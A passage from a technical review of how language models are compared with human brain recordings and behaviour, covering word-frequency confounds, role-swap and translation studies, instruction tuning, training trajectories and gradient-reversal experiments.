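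Neither of their baselines included word frequency. A small model's surprisal follows frequency more closely than a large model's, so if the language network responds more strongly to rare words, the small model's surprisal will predict more of that response. The trend could then reflect the brain's response to frequency, even if large models represented the effect of context just as well as small ones. Adding frequency might not remove the trend, since it persisted in reading times when Oh and colleagues included frequency, but the fMRI result can't show whether frequency explains it.

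Kuribayashi and colleagues controlled for frequency and length in their N400 data. Surprisal improved the fit in all the datasets, but only very slightly in several. They measured the fit on the same data they used for fitting, where an extra predictor can never make it worse, so the smallest gains are not evidence that surprisal adds anything beyond frequency and length. Shimizu and colleagues' study of speech models provides stronger evidence that something beyond frequency can match brain activity, because its result held when they added word frequency.

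### How frequency shapes model vectors

Researchers often measure how alike two vectors are by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles:

cosine similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

In 2022, Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues reported that in BERT, a model from 2018, cosine similarity understates the similarity of frequent words compared with human judgments. They suggested that vectors for a frequent word spread over a larger region than those for a rare word. For example, suppose two uses of a rare word have the vectors (4, 1) and (4, −1), and two uses of a common word have (4, 3) and (4, −3). The cosine similarity is 0.88 for the rare word and 0.28 for the common one, even if people judge both pairs equally close in meaning.

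Such effects can hide a real match in representational similarity analysis (RSA), but frequency can also produce a false one. For example, "dog" and "newt" are both animals, and "house" and "yurt" are both dwellings, but "dog" and "house" are common words, while "newt" and "yurt" are rare. If a model and a brain area both grouped these words by frequency, RSA would give them a high score even though neither had grouped the words by meaning.

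Frequency also affects which relations a model represents in a simple form. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied factual relations, such as the one between a country and its capital. For some relations, a single linear formula, o ≈ Ws + b, converts the vector s for any first item (the country) into approximately the vector o from which the model produces the second (the capital). To test whether the formula captures something the model uses, the researchers changed the vector for one item and checked whether the model gave the answer for another. With a good formula for musicians and their instruments, they could make the model say that Miles Davis played the guitar.

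They tested OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, whose training texts are public, and counted how often the two parts of each fact occurred together. In the OLMo models, the edits worked more often when the two parts occurred together more often, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlations with each part's individual frequency were lower, at 0.66 and 0.59. The formula worked for nearly every item once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 to 4,000 times on average, depending on the model. This held both early and late in training.

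A model can also recall facts for which no such formula works well. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average in the training text of the larger OLMo model. The model named the right constellation 84% of the time, but the edits succeeded only 44% of the time. This matters for brain comparisons because an encoding model is also linear. If word meanings behave like these facts, which Merullo and colleagues did not test, an encoding model could miss information about rare words that the language model stores in a more complicated form. The language model would then appear to contain less information about rare words than it does.

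### Ways to control for frequency

The most common remedy is to add frequency to the regression. The formula for surprisal shows what this does. Let S be a word's surprisal, U its unigram surprisal and G the help from the context, so that S = U − G. A regression with weight a on surprisal and weight b on unigram surprisal predicts

aS + bU = (a + b)U − aG

Adjusting b can give U any total weight, so the weight a depends only on whether G, the help from the context, predicts reading time. This is a good control if the question is whether people use context as the model does.

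Controlling for frequency works only as well as the measure of frequency. Researchers count words in web pages, books or subtitles, which may differ from what their volunteers have read and heard, and any error leaves some of the frequency effect in the data, where it can be mistaken for an effect of surprisal. The effect of frequency may also be nonlinear, so Riccio and Maturo repeated their test with the square and cube of frequency added. The choice of baseline can also change how models compare. Michaelov and Levy cite evidence that adding the surprisal of single words and word pairs improves the fit more for better language models, presumably because those models' surprisal contains less of that information.

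Analysing words in frequency bands, as Oh and colleagues did, shows where a mismatch occurs without assuming a shape for the frequency effect. But each band contains only a fifth of the words, so the estimates are noisier. Frequency still varies within a band, especially the rarest one, which may contain both a word that occurs once in 100,000 words and one that occurs once in 10 million. The bands also contain different types of word, so a difference between them may come from word type rather than frequency. The most common fifth consists largely of words like "the" and "of", while names and technical terms are concentrated in the rarest.

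In a new experiment, researchers can instead choose words matched for frequency, such as animal and tool names that are equally common and equally long. Frequency then can't explain why a brain area responds differently to the two groups. But matching leaves a small and possibly unusual set of words. If animal names are generally rarer than tool names, the matched list will contain unusually common animal names and unusually rare tool names, and the result may not apply to other animal and tool names. Researchers also can't match the words in a story or newspaper article that people have already read in the scanner.

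All three methods can remove real meaning along with frequency. People both talk more and know more about dogs than about newts. If a brain area responds to how much a person knows about a thing, and a model represents this too, a regression that includes frequency may attribute much of the match to frequency alone. Predictability raises the same problem. Oh and colleagues give two possible explanations for their result. Frequency may affect reading separately from predictability, or large models may have learned so much about rare words that their surprisal no longer reflects how predictable those words are to people. If the second explanation is right, a frequency regressor partly corrects for the model's failure to predict as people do, and the effect it captures comes from human prediction. Researchers can show this uncertainty by reporting the model's score both with and without frequency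 in the regression. A match that disappears when frequency is added could still concern meaning, but showing this would require words whose meaning and frequency vary independently.

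## Sentences built to separate words from meaning

Controlling for word content or frequency in a regression often removes some of the meaning as well. Researchers can avoid this by writing sentences in which words and meaning vary separately. Swapping the roles in "the dog bit the man" gives "the man bit the dog", which has a different meaning but the same words. Translating the sentence into French changes the words and keeps the meaning. Language models have matched people poorly on the role swaps and fairly well on the translations. A model that represented little more than which things a sentence mentions could produce both results.

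### Role swaps in the scanner

Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations of sentence meaning*, took six sentences and developed each into a set of 18. One set begins with "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director", which they changed in three main ways:

- Swapping roles: "the director brought the cameraman to the equipment".
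- Substituting a word: "the cameraman sold the equipment to the director".
- Adding modifiers: "the cameraman begrudgingly brought the awkward equipment up from the basement to the director".

A swap changes the event but keeps the same words, whereas adding modifiers introduces new words but leaves the event much the same. If a model represents only the words, it should therefore place the swapped sentence closest to the original. If it represents the event, it should place the modified sentence closer. Many of the 108 sentences combine several changes. All of them are grammatical and describe an event, though sometimes an odd one, whereas earlier experiments used scrambled sentences.

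The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs. In 4,860 pairs, the two sentences come from different sets and share few words, so any model can tell them apart by vocabulary. The critical pairs are the remaining 918, in which both sentences come from the same set. A score over all the pairs depends mostly on the 4,860 easy pairs, for the same reason that the nurse and the doctor raised the RSA score in the earlier example about dogs.

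Thirty people read each sentence four times in an fMRI scanner, not counting nine whom the researchers excluded for inattention or head movement. The scanner had a 7-tesla magnet, compared with the usual 3 tesla, and recorded voxels 1.6 millimetres wide. Each person saw the sentences in a different random order. The researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare each model with activity in each person's language network, controlling for the difference in length between the sentences in each pair. RSA fits no weights, so the results can't come from the leak between training and test sentences that inflated scores on Pereira2018.

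They compared four main kinds of model. The word average takes the mean of a sentence's static word embeddings. The transformer score is the average of the separate scores of five models, ERNIE 2.0, AMRBart, SentBERT, DefSent and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, all from 2022 or earlier. A third model converts each sentence into a graph of its participants and their relations, and counts how many connections two graphs share. The fourth, called VerbNet-CN, represents semantic roles explicitly. GPT-4 first labels the parts of a sentence with eight roles, including the verb, the agent (who acts) and the patient (who is acted on). The model then averages the static word embeddings within each role and compares two sentences role by role:

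similarity = Σ wᵣsᵣ / Σ wᵣ

Here sᵣ is 0.5 plus the cosine similarity of the two sentences' vectors for role r, or zero if only one sentence has that role. The weight wᵣ is 3 for the verb, 2 for the main participants, and 0.5 for details such as manner and location. Suppose "dog" and "man" have a cosine similarity of 0.2. For "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog", sᵣ is 1.5 for the verb and 0.7 for both the agent and the patient. Leaving out roles that neither sentence has, the similarity is (3 × 1.5 + 2 × 0.7 + 2 × 0.7)/7, or 1.04. For "the dog bit the man" and "the dog savagely bit the man in the park", it is (3 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.5 + 2 × 1.5)/8, or 1.31. The sentence with added details is therefore closer to the original under the role model, whereas the word average gives the swapped sentence the maximum similarity of 1.

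### What matched the brain

Fodor and colleagues preregistered the prediction that, on the critical pairs, the role model would match the brain best, the transformers second best and the word average worst. The results confirmed this order, with brain correlations in the language network of 0.070 for the role model, −0.045 for the transformers and −0.204 for the word average. The graph model, for which they had made no prediction, scored 0.047, not significantly different from the role model's score. Over all 5,778 pairs, every model had a positive correlation, and the transformers and the word average differed by only 0.001.

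Nearly all the individual transformers and static word embeddings correlated negatively with the brain data on the critical pairs, meaning that the pairs a model treated as most alike tended to be those to which the brain responded most differently. The exception was DefSent, a model trained to match words with their dictionary definitions.

The best score, 0.070, looks tiny, but judging it requires the noise ceiling, which the paper's main text doesn't give for the scans. The results do set a lower limit. Reversing the word average's similarities, so that the pairs it ranked most alike became the least alike, would give a correlation of 0.204. The ceiling must be at least that high, so the role model reached at most about a third of it. Noise in the scans can't explain this shortfall, so explicit semantic roles leave most of the repeatable pattern in the brain data unexplained.

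Some of that pattern may have little to do with roles. Pairs of long sentences produced very similar brain activity regardless of their meaning. The long sentences in a set also have the most modifiers, so they may share a smaller proportion of their words. Together, these effects could give the word average a negative score even if brain activity didn't reflect who did what to whom. Controlling for the difference in length doesn't solve this, because two long sentences differ little in length. Fodor and colleagues therefore also controlled for the length of the shorter sentence in each pair, and got similar results. They suggest several causes for the effect of length, including memory load and the fact that their long sentences all contain much the same roles. If the roles are responsible, this control removes part of what the study was meant to measure.

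For its statistical tests, the team had planned to resample both the participants and the sentences to see how much the results varied. It resampled only the participants because it had constructed the sentences deliberately instead of sampling them from a larger collection. The results should therefore hold for other people who read these sentences, but six base sentences are weak support for a claim about English in general.

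### The reviewers' objections

*eLife* published the reviews of an earlier version of *When word order matters*, along with the researchers' replies. One reviewer worried about visual confounds. Two sentences that look alike on a screen evoke similar activity in the visual cortex, and activity in language areas partly correlates with this visual activity. The graph model matched activity in the visual cortex better than in any other area tested. In response, the researchers controlled for the similarity of activity in the visual cortex, averaged over participants. The transformers' scores fell much more than the role model's, which stayed positive on the critical pairs.

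The same problem appears in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, a 2024 model that Fodor and colleagues analysed layer by layer. Most layers had negative scores on the critical pairs, but layers 2 and 3 had slightly positive scores, close to the role model's. The similarities in these two layers largely followed sentence length and appearance. Over all pairs, layer 2 scored highest before the visual control and a layer near 28 scored highest after it, so choosing the highest score without the control would have selected a layer that matched the brain mainly through how the sentences looked.

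The reviewer also objected that the models used different measures of similarity. The vector models used cosine similarity, while the role and graph models each used their own. The choice of measure matters, because comparing the same graphs by a different method made the brain correlation much lower. The researchers repeated the analysis with a second measure for the vector models and found a similar pattern. They accept that each score reflects both the model and its measure, and consider this mostly unavoidable when comparing such different models.

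The weights in the role model make this objection stronger. They give manner and location a quarter of the weight of the main participants, so modifiers lower the similarity only slightly. That alone could improve the match, even if brain activity did not reflect swapped roles. The weights come from an earlier study, so the team did not choose them to fit these scans. A useful control would be a word average that gave these modifiers the same low weight but still ignored roles. The reviewer also suggested scoring each kind of pair separately, especially the swaps. The researchers declined, arguing that the informative comparisons are across kinds of pair and that few pairs would remain in each group. Plots of all the pairs do show that the role and graph models gave swapped sentences distinctly lower similarities than modified ones, as needed to match the brain data. But the published correlations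 don't separate the effect of swaps from that of modifiers.

The reviewer also pointed out that a transformer did best over all sentence pairs, so transformers may still be the more human-like models in general. That ranking predates the visual control, and the early layer of Llama 3 shows why it is weak evidence. The researchers also say they were always mainly interested in the critical pairs. Both views are reasonable because they concern different claims. A transformer may well be the best available predictor of brain responses to varied sentences but a poor model of how the brain represents roles.

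### Human ratings and GPT-4's answers

For behavioural evidence, Fodor and colleagues asked 502 people online to rate the similarity of pairs of the same sentences on a scale from 1 to 7, and kept the ratings from the 486 who passed the attention checks. Each critical pair received about 22 ratings. The table compares the models' correlations with these ratings and with the brain data.

| Model | Brain, critical pairs | Ratings, critical pairs | Ratings, all pairs |
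|---|---|---|---|
| Word average | −0.204 | 0.437 | 0.510 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 | 0.564 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 | 0.416 |
| Semantic roles | 0.070 | 0.683 | 0.461 |

On the critical pairs, the transformers matched people's similarity ratings almost as well as the role-based model did, and over all pairs they matched them better. OpenAI's embedding model and the word average overestimated how similar people found swapped sentences, while the role-based and graph models underestimated it.

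The researchers also asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to rate the similarity of each pair of sentences from 0 to 1. Its ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.838 on the critical pairs, the highest correlation of any model. The human ratings had a reliability of 0.954 on these pairs, so even a perfect model could reach a correlation of only about √0.954, or 0.98. GPT-4 reached about 86% of that maximum.

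Fodor and colleagues conclude that "human-like linguistic behaviour does not entail human-like linguistic representations". This is probably true, but their data don't show it within any one model, because the ratings came from GPT-4 and the vectors came from other, mostly much smaller models. GPT-4's own vectors might have matched the brain better. To test the claim, researchers would need to collect ratings from a model with public weights and score its vectors on the same sentences. Fodor and colleagues had Llama 3's vectors, for example, but report no ratings from it.

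The team averaged the final-layer vectors of all the words in a sentence, which could also hide information about roles that Llama 3 encodes. Llama 3 processes text from left to right, so this average mixes the few vectors computed after the whole event is clear with earlier ones that cannot reflect it. GPT-4 also labelled the roles for the role model, so a transformer supplied the information that improved the match. The researchers accept that transformers encode roles and can use them, but they claim that the models' sentence vectors are not arranged as the brain's responses are.

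The human ratings barely correlated with brain similarity on the critical pairs. Fodor and colleagues call this surprising and suggest two reasons. First, the raters compared two sentences directly and were told to consider both the words and the overall meaning, while different people read one sentence at a time in the scanner. Second, seeing many nearly identical sentences may have changed how the raters judged them. Unreliable ratings can't be the cause, because their reliability was 0.954, and the scans contained enough signal for the word average to reach a correlation of −0.204.

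This result makes the brain scores harder to interpret as evidence about meaning. On the critical pairs, people tended to rate sentences with similar words as similar, so the word average correlated with the ratings at 0.437. But the brain tended to respond to such pairs less similarly. If the brain similarities followed meaning as people judge it, the word average should have had a positive score on the brain data too. The scans show that the language network's responses don't simply reflect shared vocabulary. It is unclear whether the roles themselves, the length and complexity of the sentences, or something else about their structure explains the rest.

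### Who did what to whom in model vectors

Denning and colleagues' comparison of passive and role-reversed sentences, described earlier, used no brain recordings. It also included sentences that described the same event in new words. People rated "the attorney rescued the writer" and the passive version as about equally similar to "the lawyer saved the author". In all four models (BERT, GPT2-Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon), the reworded sentence was further from the original than "the author saved the lawyer", which uses the original words but reverses the event.

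The team compared whole vectors, so a model could fail this test either because it had no information about roles or because it stored that information in a few numbers that barely affect the overall similarity. The researchers ran a second experiment to find out which. They wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 grammatical structures, ranging from "the man gave the woman the milk" to "it was the woman who the milk was given to by the man". Each structure appeared in two versions, one with the man as the giver and one with the woman. They trained a linear classifier to decide from the model vectors whether two sentences had the same giver and receiver. The classifier could rely on any useful numbers in the vectors and ignore the rest, as an encoding model can.

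The researchers varied the sentence structures to prevent shortcuts. With only simple active and passive sentences, a classifier could succeed by checking whether the nouns had changed places and whether just one of the sentences contained "by". They therefore trained the classifier on ten structures and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 possible test pairs.

The classifier beat chance (50%) on most layers, but its accuracy rarely exceeded 60%. It did best on layer 5 of GPT2-Small, averaging roughly 63%. Accuracy on that layer ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which structures the researchers had held out, so the classifier had probably learned cues specific to some structures. The researchers acknowledge that a linear classifier can also miss information stored in a more complicated form.

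Attention heads did much better. The researchers tested those of BERT because their method needed a model in which words can draw on both earlier and later words. The classifier was correct 79% of the time using the attention weights of a single head in layer 11. In most structures, this head gave more weight to the agent than to the patient when updating the verb's vector, regardless of their positions in the sentence. The experiment doesn't show whether BERT's predictions depend on this head. Testing that would require changing the head's activity and observing the output.

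For comparison, when the sentences differed in one or two grammatical features, about 70% of the human participants rated a pair with the same roles as more similar than a pair with reversed roles. The participants only rated similarity and weren't told to attend to who gave what to whom, so the figure reflects how much roles influenced their ratings, not how many of them could have named the giver. It therefore doesn't show that the attention head understands roles better than people do.

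In both studies, model vectors for swapped sentences were too similar, but the transformers came much closer to human ratings in the study by Fodor and colleagues. One likely reason is that their critical pairs also include many with substituted or added words, which transformers handle well. The models also differed, as Denning and colleagues deliberately chose models trained only to predict words, while several in the fMRI study were further trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings. Neither study tested the vectors of a current large model.

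### One encoding model for many languages

Translating a sentence changes nearly all its words but keeps most of its meaning. In *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain*, De Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues (2026) used translation to compare brain responses in speakers of 21 languages. They relied on multilingual language models, which represent sentences from different languages as vectors in a single space, where the vectors for "dog" and the French "chien" lie close together.

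The researchers fitted encoding models to fMRI recordings from speakers of some languages, then applied the same weights, without further fitting, to sentences in a language they had left out. For example, a model fitted to French speech predicted part of the brain's response to Vietnamese, as Венжега (2026) reported in *Ученые сообщили о сходстве реакции мозга на разные языки*, an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*. The transfer worked across language families, kinds of material and ways of presenting it.

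In the preprint, the average correlation between predicted and recorded activity was about 0.23 within a language and 0.22 for a language left out. This small difference may understate how much accuracy an encoding model loses when it moves to a new language, because a model fitted on many languages can learn from far more recordings than one fitted on a single language.

An early abstract, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, lists 24 participants for the 12 languages with existing recordings and 27 for the nine with new ones, or two to three per language. With so few speakers of each language, the study is much better evidence for what the 21 languages have in common than for how any two of them differ. The team tested 20 models from eight families, according to the same abstract, so the transfer doesn't depend on one particular model.

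If an encoding model predicts responses to a language it was not fitted on, it can't be relying on the spelling or sound of particular words. Learning how a French speaker's voxel responds to the letters or sounds of "chien" wouldn't help it predict responses to Vietnamese. Successful prediction across languages therefore rules out many other explanations for a match within one language, including the letter counts that let text models predict activity in auditory areas.

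Other confounds, such as word frequency, sentence length and topic, survive translation. The word for "dog" is more common than the word for "mortgage" in most languages, and a long sentence usually stays long. A voxel that responds more to stories about animals than to stories about money would do so in any language. The abstract of an earlier version, *Multilingual Computational Models Capture a Shared Meaning Component in Brain Responses across 21 Languages*, claims only that the shared component "appears to be related to a shared meaning space", which is about as much as the transfer can establish by itself.

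The finding is also mainly about people. The researchers used the language models as a common code for comparing the brains of, say, Korean and Spanish speakers. In MIT's announcement, *Many languages, one common neural code*, Veerakone (2026) goes further and writes that large language models "interpret language much like the human brain". Successful transfer shows that the model vectors contain some information that helps predict activity in all these brains, but not that the models and the brains interpret a sentence by similar steps.

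Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space across different languages*, found a similar transfer among native speakers of English, Chinese and French who all listened to the same story. Language models trained on the different languages arranged their vectors similarly, especially in the middle layers, so a shared space can arise without training one model on all the languages. But the story's opening, scenes and ending came in the same order in each language, so brain activity that rises at the start of a story and then levels off would transfer between languages even if it had nothing to do with the words. The 21-language study used a wider range of materials, which partly protects it from this problem.

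Gallant Lab's *Bilingual language processing relies on shared semantic representations that are modulated by* (2026) reports fMRI recordings of bilinguals reading stories in English and Chinese. Their brains responded to meaning in largely the same way in both languages, with systematic differences in the finer details. A match between a model and the brain that transfers across languages could therefore capture the broad organisation of meaning but miss how a particular language shapes it.

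### Paraphrases and pictures

Paraphrases allow a similar test within one language. In *Modeling the Language Cortex with Form-Independent and Enriched Representations of Sentence Meaning*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini write 70 paraphrases of each sentence that volunteers had read in the scanner. They ran the paraphrases through language models (including BERT, GPT2-XL, Llama 3 and Gemma 3), averaged the resulting vectors, and used the average to predict the brain's response to the original sentence.

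On Pereira2018, an average of five or fewer paraphrases predicted brain responses less well than the original sentence. Scores rose as the researchers added more paraphrases, and with the strongest models the average sometimes outperformed the original. This is probably because averaging cancels out each paraphrase's peculiarities of wording, which the brain never encountered, and keeps the common content. Averaging helped less on Tuckute2024, whose sentences are only six words long and often abstract, and the original wording usually remained the best predictor. Saha and colleagues conclude that the language network's response has a large component that depends on content and a smaller one that depends on form.

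They also asked for paraphrases with added details that a reader might assume, such as maple syrup for "I had a pancake". On Pereira2018, a small number of these predicted brain activity substantially better than the original sentence. The researchers take this as a sign that the brain fills in more of the background than language models do. Topic could also explain part of the gain. The details added to a sentence about beekeeping would probably include honey, hives and stings, which would make the sentence's vector more typical of the topic. That would improve predictions wherever the brain's response depends on what a passage is about, especially if other sentences from the passage were in the training data.

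In the most extreme version of the test, the researchers replaced the sentences with pictures. An image generator, Stable Diffusion, produced up to 100 pictures for each sentence, and image-recognition networks converted them into vectors. When averaged over many pictures, these vectors predicted responses in the brain's language network about as well as some of the language models did, even when the image-recognition network had never been trained on text. Because the vectors came from pictures, the match can't depend on grammar or patterns of word use.

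A second set of pictures shows the limits of this result. For "the boy is eating pancakes", the researchers generated separate pictures for "boy" and "pancakes", which contain no information about who is eating what, and averaged their vectors. With enough pictures, these averages predicted brain activity better than several language models given the same content words, although full sentences still had some advantage. Prediction in these datasets therefore seems to depend mostly on which things a sentence mentions. This agrees with the finding by Feghhi and colleagues that static word embeddings account for most of GPT2-XL's score.

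### Do the two designs conflict?

The opening example of averaged word vectors shows how a single model could produce both sets of results. If a multilingual version gives French words the same vectors as their English equivalents, "the dog bit the man" and its French translation have the same average. An encoding model fitted to English speakers would make the same prediction for French speakers, and it would often be right if the sentences covered varied topics. The model would also pass the paraphrase test if the paraphrases used words with similar vectors. But "the man bit the dog" also has the same average, so the model would fail every role swap.

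The findings about the brain are compatible as well. The language network may represent an event in a form that doesn't depend on the words or the language, and that form may include who did what to whom. Translation and paraphrase provide evidence that the form doesn't depend on the words, while the role swaps provide evidence that something about sentence structure matters. The findings appear to conflict because the papers use "meaning" differently. De Varda and colleagues use it for what survives translation, and Fodor and colleagues use it for something that must also change when two participants exchange roles.

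The methods also differ, which could exaggerate the contrast. The translation and paraphrase studies fitted encoding models, whereas the role-swap study used RSA, which can miss a match that an encoding model would find. A transformer could contain a small amount of information about roles that matches the brain well and still have a negative RSA score on the critical pairs. Researchers could check this by fitting an encoding model on five of the six sets of sentences and testing whether it can distinguish the brain's responses to swapped sentences in the sixth. The results from Denning and colleagues suggest that older models would do poorly on this test, but their classifier was trained without brain data.

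Combining the two designs would be a stricter test. English marks roles mainly by word order, while Russian marks them mostly by word endings. A Russian sentence can mention the man first and the dog last and still mean that the dog bit the man. Researchers could fit an encoding model to English speakers' brain responses to role-swapped sentences, then test it on Russian speakers reading about the same events in varied word orders. If the model's predictions followed who bit whom, neither the particular words nor their order could explain the match.

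## When brain evidence and behavioural evidence disagree

In the role-swap study, people's similarity ratings were almost unrelated to how similarly their brains responded to the same sentences. If two human measures are unrelated, a model that reproduces one perfectly will score close to zero on the other. A model can therefore match people's brain activity but not their behaviour, or the reverse, without any mistake in either measurement. But mistakes can produce the same pattern, so researchers should check the measurements before interpreting a disagreement.

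### Four possible outcomes

| Brain | Behaviour | What the outcome supports | Errors that could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match | Match | The model has information related to both the brain response and the behaviour | A confound such as word frequency affects both |
| Match | No match | The model has information related to the brain response, but its output differs from what people do | A leak between training and test data raises the brain score, or the behavioural test suits the model badly |
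| No match | Match | The model behaves like people, perhaps by different steps | Noisy recordings or an insensitive method hide a real brain match, or the model uses a shortcut in the behavioural test |
| No match | No match | The model, tested in this way, predicts people poorly | Both measures are too noisy, or the researcher chose the wrong layer |

Even when a model matches both brain and behavioural data, the two matches may be unrelated. For example, ten of the numbers in a model's vector might predict activity in a brain area because they vary with the topic, while ten others predict reading times because they vary with word length.

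Most studies change something about a model, such as its training, and check whether its brain and behavioural scores change together, rather than only reporting whether the two match.

### Instruction tuning

*Instruction tuning* trains a language model further on examples of instructions and suitable responses. In *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain*, Aw, Montariol and colleagues (2023) asked whether this training also makes models process language more like people do. They compared 8 ordinary models from the T5 and LLaMA families with 17 instruction-tuned versions. The models had 77 million to 33 billion parameters, and all date from 2023 or earlier.

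The team fitted encoding models to three fMRI datasets: Pereira2018, recordings of five people listening to stories, and recordings of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book. Instruction tuning raised the brain score on all three, by an average of 6.2%. That percentage is relative to a small correlation, so the absolute gain was small. For example, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 0.220, and its instruction-tuned version, Vicuna-13B, scored 0.229.

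The behavioural evidence was the reading times from 179 people that Schrimpf and colleagues had used. In half of the models, instruction tuning lowered the correlation with reading times or left it unchanged.

The two scores came from different parts of the model, which may be why the match appears to have improved only in the brain. The brain score used whichever layer did best, while the reading-time score used the model's final word probabilities. Instruction tuning changes those probabilities directly, because it trains the model to write responses instead of continuing ordinary text. An intermediate layer might have fitted reading times better after tuning, as intermediate layers often do.

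Learning to follow instructions accounts for only part of the gain in brain score from instruction tuning. When Aw and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the same examples with the instructions removed, its brain score still rose, though by less. The gain may also depend on the data. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (Sourati, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Gao and colleagues in which two instruction-tuned LLaMA models predicted fMRI recordings of readers no better than the original models did.

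### Following models through training

A second approach is to test the same model repeatedly as it learns. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, at 34 points during training on about 300 billion tokens. They used five sets of brain recordings. They held out whole stories or topics so that shuffled splits could not inflate the scores, and took 128 units from every model so that longer vectors could not either.

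The brain match stayed near its untrained level for the first 128 million tokens, then rose steeply. It peaked at 2–8 billion tokens, within the first 3% of training, then levelled off or declined. The untrained models reached about half the score of trained ones. An untrained transformer did best when it could combine words and had information about their positions, which fits the earlier finding that position alone predicts much of the brain response.

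The team compared this curve with the models' results on two kinds of test. Grammar tests check whether a model gives "the dogs bite" a higher probability than "the dogs bites". Knowledge and reasoning tests include science questions and everyday physical problems. Grammar scores tracked the brain match significantly more closely than knowledge and reasoning scores did. By about 4 billion tokens of training, the models had learned most of what the grammar tests measure, but their knowledge and reasoning kept improving long after the brain match had stopped improving.

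AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that grammatical competence "actively drives" the brain match early in training. The training curves can't establish this, because anything else a model learns early, such as which words are common or what single words mean, would track the brain match in the same way. Single words account for most of GPT2-XL's score on Pereira2018. The brain match also began to rise before the grammar scores did. The researchers suggest that pass-or-fail grammar tests may hide gradual progress, which is possible but untested.

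Their result also seems to contradict that of Aw's team, who found that brain scores correlated strongly with world knowledge (0.81) and only weakly with most kinds of problem-solving. But brain scores correlated even more strongly with model size (0.95), and larger models know more. When AlKhamissi's team used 128 units from every model, size no longer reliably predicted the brain match. The link with world knowledge may therefore be largely a by-product of size. Both teams focused on language areas, so these results don't rule out a link between a model's reasoning and activity elsewhere in the brain.

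For behavioural evidence, AlKhamissi's team used the same reading-time data as Aw's team. Over about the first 2 billion training tokens, the models' brain match and their fit to reading times rose together. After that the relation faded, and in the larger models it turned negative. Whether the two kinds of evidence seem to agree therefore depends on when in training the models are tested. Some of the early agreement may come from word frequency, which models learn first and which the reading-time correlation did not control for.

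Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, also measured both kinds of match, in GPT-2-type models with 124 million parameters. To imitate how evolution prepares a brain for learning, they trained a network on 4 billion tokens, removed the weakest 20% of its connections, kept only the sign of each remaining one, and trained it again. After six generations of this process, about a quarter of the connections were left. They then trained a model that started with this wiring on just 100 million tokens, roughly a child's exposure to language by age ten. One comparison model started with equally sparse but random wiring, and another with all its connections.

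The models' fit to reading times peaked about an eighth of the way through the final training and then fell. The model with inherited wiring reached the highest peak. The model with random wiring was the worst at predicting words, yet it still fit reading times surprisingly well. On brain recordings of five people who read 1,000 sentences, the model with inherited wiring consistently beat the one with random wiring and did about as well as the one with all its connections. The inherited-wiring model's best reported correlation was 0.32, against a ceiling of 0.56. At its best, this model did well on both measures, but because the fit to reading times falls later in training, comparisons on that measure may depend on when researchers make them.

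### Training a model to predict the brain badly

None of these comparisons shows whether a model needs the information that predicts brain activity. Merlin and Toneva (2026) tried to remove that information in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*. They used BERT, GPT-2 Small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Their two fMRI datasets covered eight people reading the Harry Potter chapter and six people reading stories from a radio programme.

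The researchers gave each model two outputs and trained both at once. One continued to predict words in the text that the volunteers had read. The other learned to predict the volunteers' brain activity from the model's vectors. Training normally changes a network to reduce an output's errors. With *gradient reversal*, the brain-predicting output still learned in the normal way, but the rest of the network received the correction with its sign flipped. The network therefore changed in ways that made brain activity harder to predict from its vectors.

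Further training of any kind can damage a model, so Merlin and Toneva put a second set of models through the same procedure with the scans in scrambled order. These control models had no real link between text and brain activity to unlearn. The comparison included only cases in which the first model predicted the brain significantly worse than its control but did not differ significantly from it in predicting words.

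The researchers then ran more than 200 tests of linguistic knowledge. The models that predicted the brain badly did significantly worse overall. They scored lower in all five areas tested (syntax, meaning, word forms, reasoning and the structure of longer texts), most clearly in syntax and meaning, but averaged across models and datasets, the difference was not significant in any single area. BERT trained on the Harry Potter data did significantly worse in all five areas, and each of the other combinations of BERT or Llama with a dataset did significantly worse in two. For GPT-2, the overall drop was just short of significant on one dataset (p = 0.055) and inconsistent on the other, where training had reduced the model's match to the brain by less.

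Merlin and Toneva conclude that the brain match is necessary for linguistic competence. Their experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because they changed the match and observed the effect. But in each of the 200 tests, they trained a small classifier to extract a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's vectors, so these tests did not measure what the models wrote or predicted. They tested the models' own output only on word prediction, which the procedure was designed to preserve. The results show that some information useful for predicting brain activity is also useful for identifying grammar and meaning. They don't show that a model needs this information to use language, and the preserved word prediction is some evidence that it doesn't.

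The scrambled scans are also a weak control for how much information the procedure removes. Sentence length and the identity of single words both help to predict brain activity, and the 200 tests cover both. Training that removes this information would lower a model's scores even if the model had never represented anything as people do. A stricter control would use gradient reversal to remove an equal amount of information that doesn't predict brain activity.

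The reverse experiment gave a similar result. Models trained to better predict brain activity outperformed the scrambled controls in every combination of model and dataset. Their results against the original models were mixed, so the brain data may have partly protected the models from damage caused by further training instead of teaching them something new.

### Centaur

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur from behavioural data. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature*, they further trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments containing more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. Given the instructions and everything a participant has done so far, Centaur predicts the participant's next choice.

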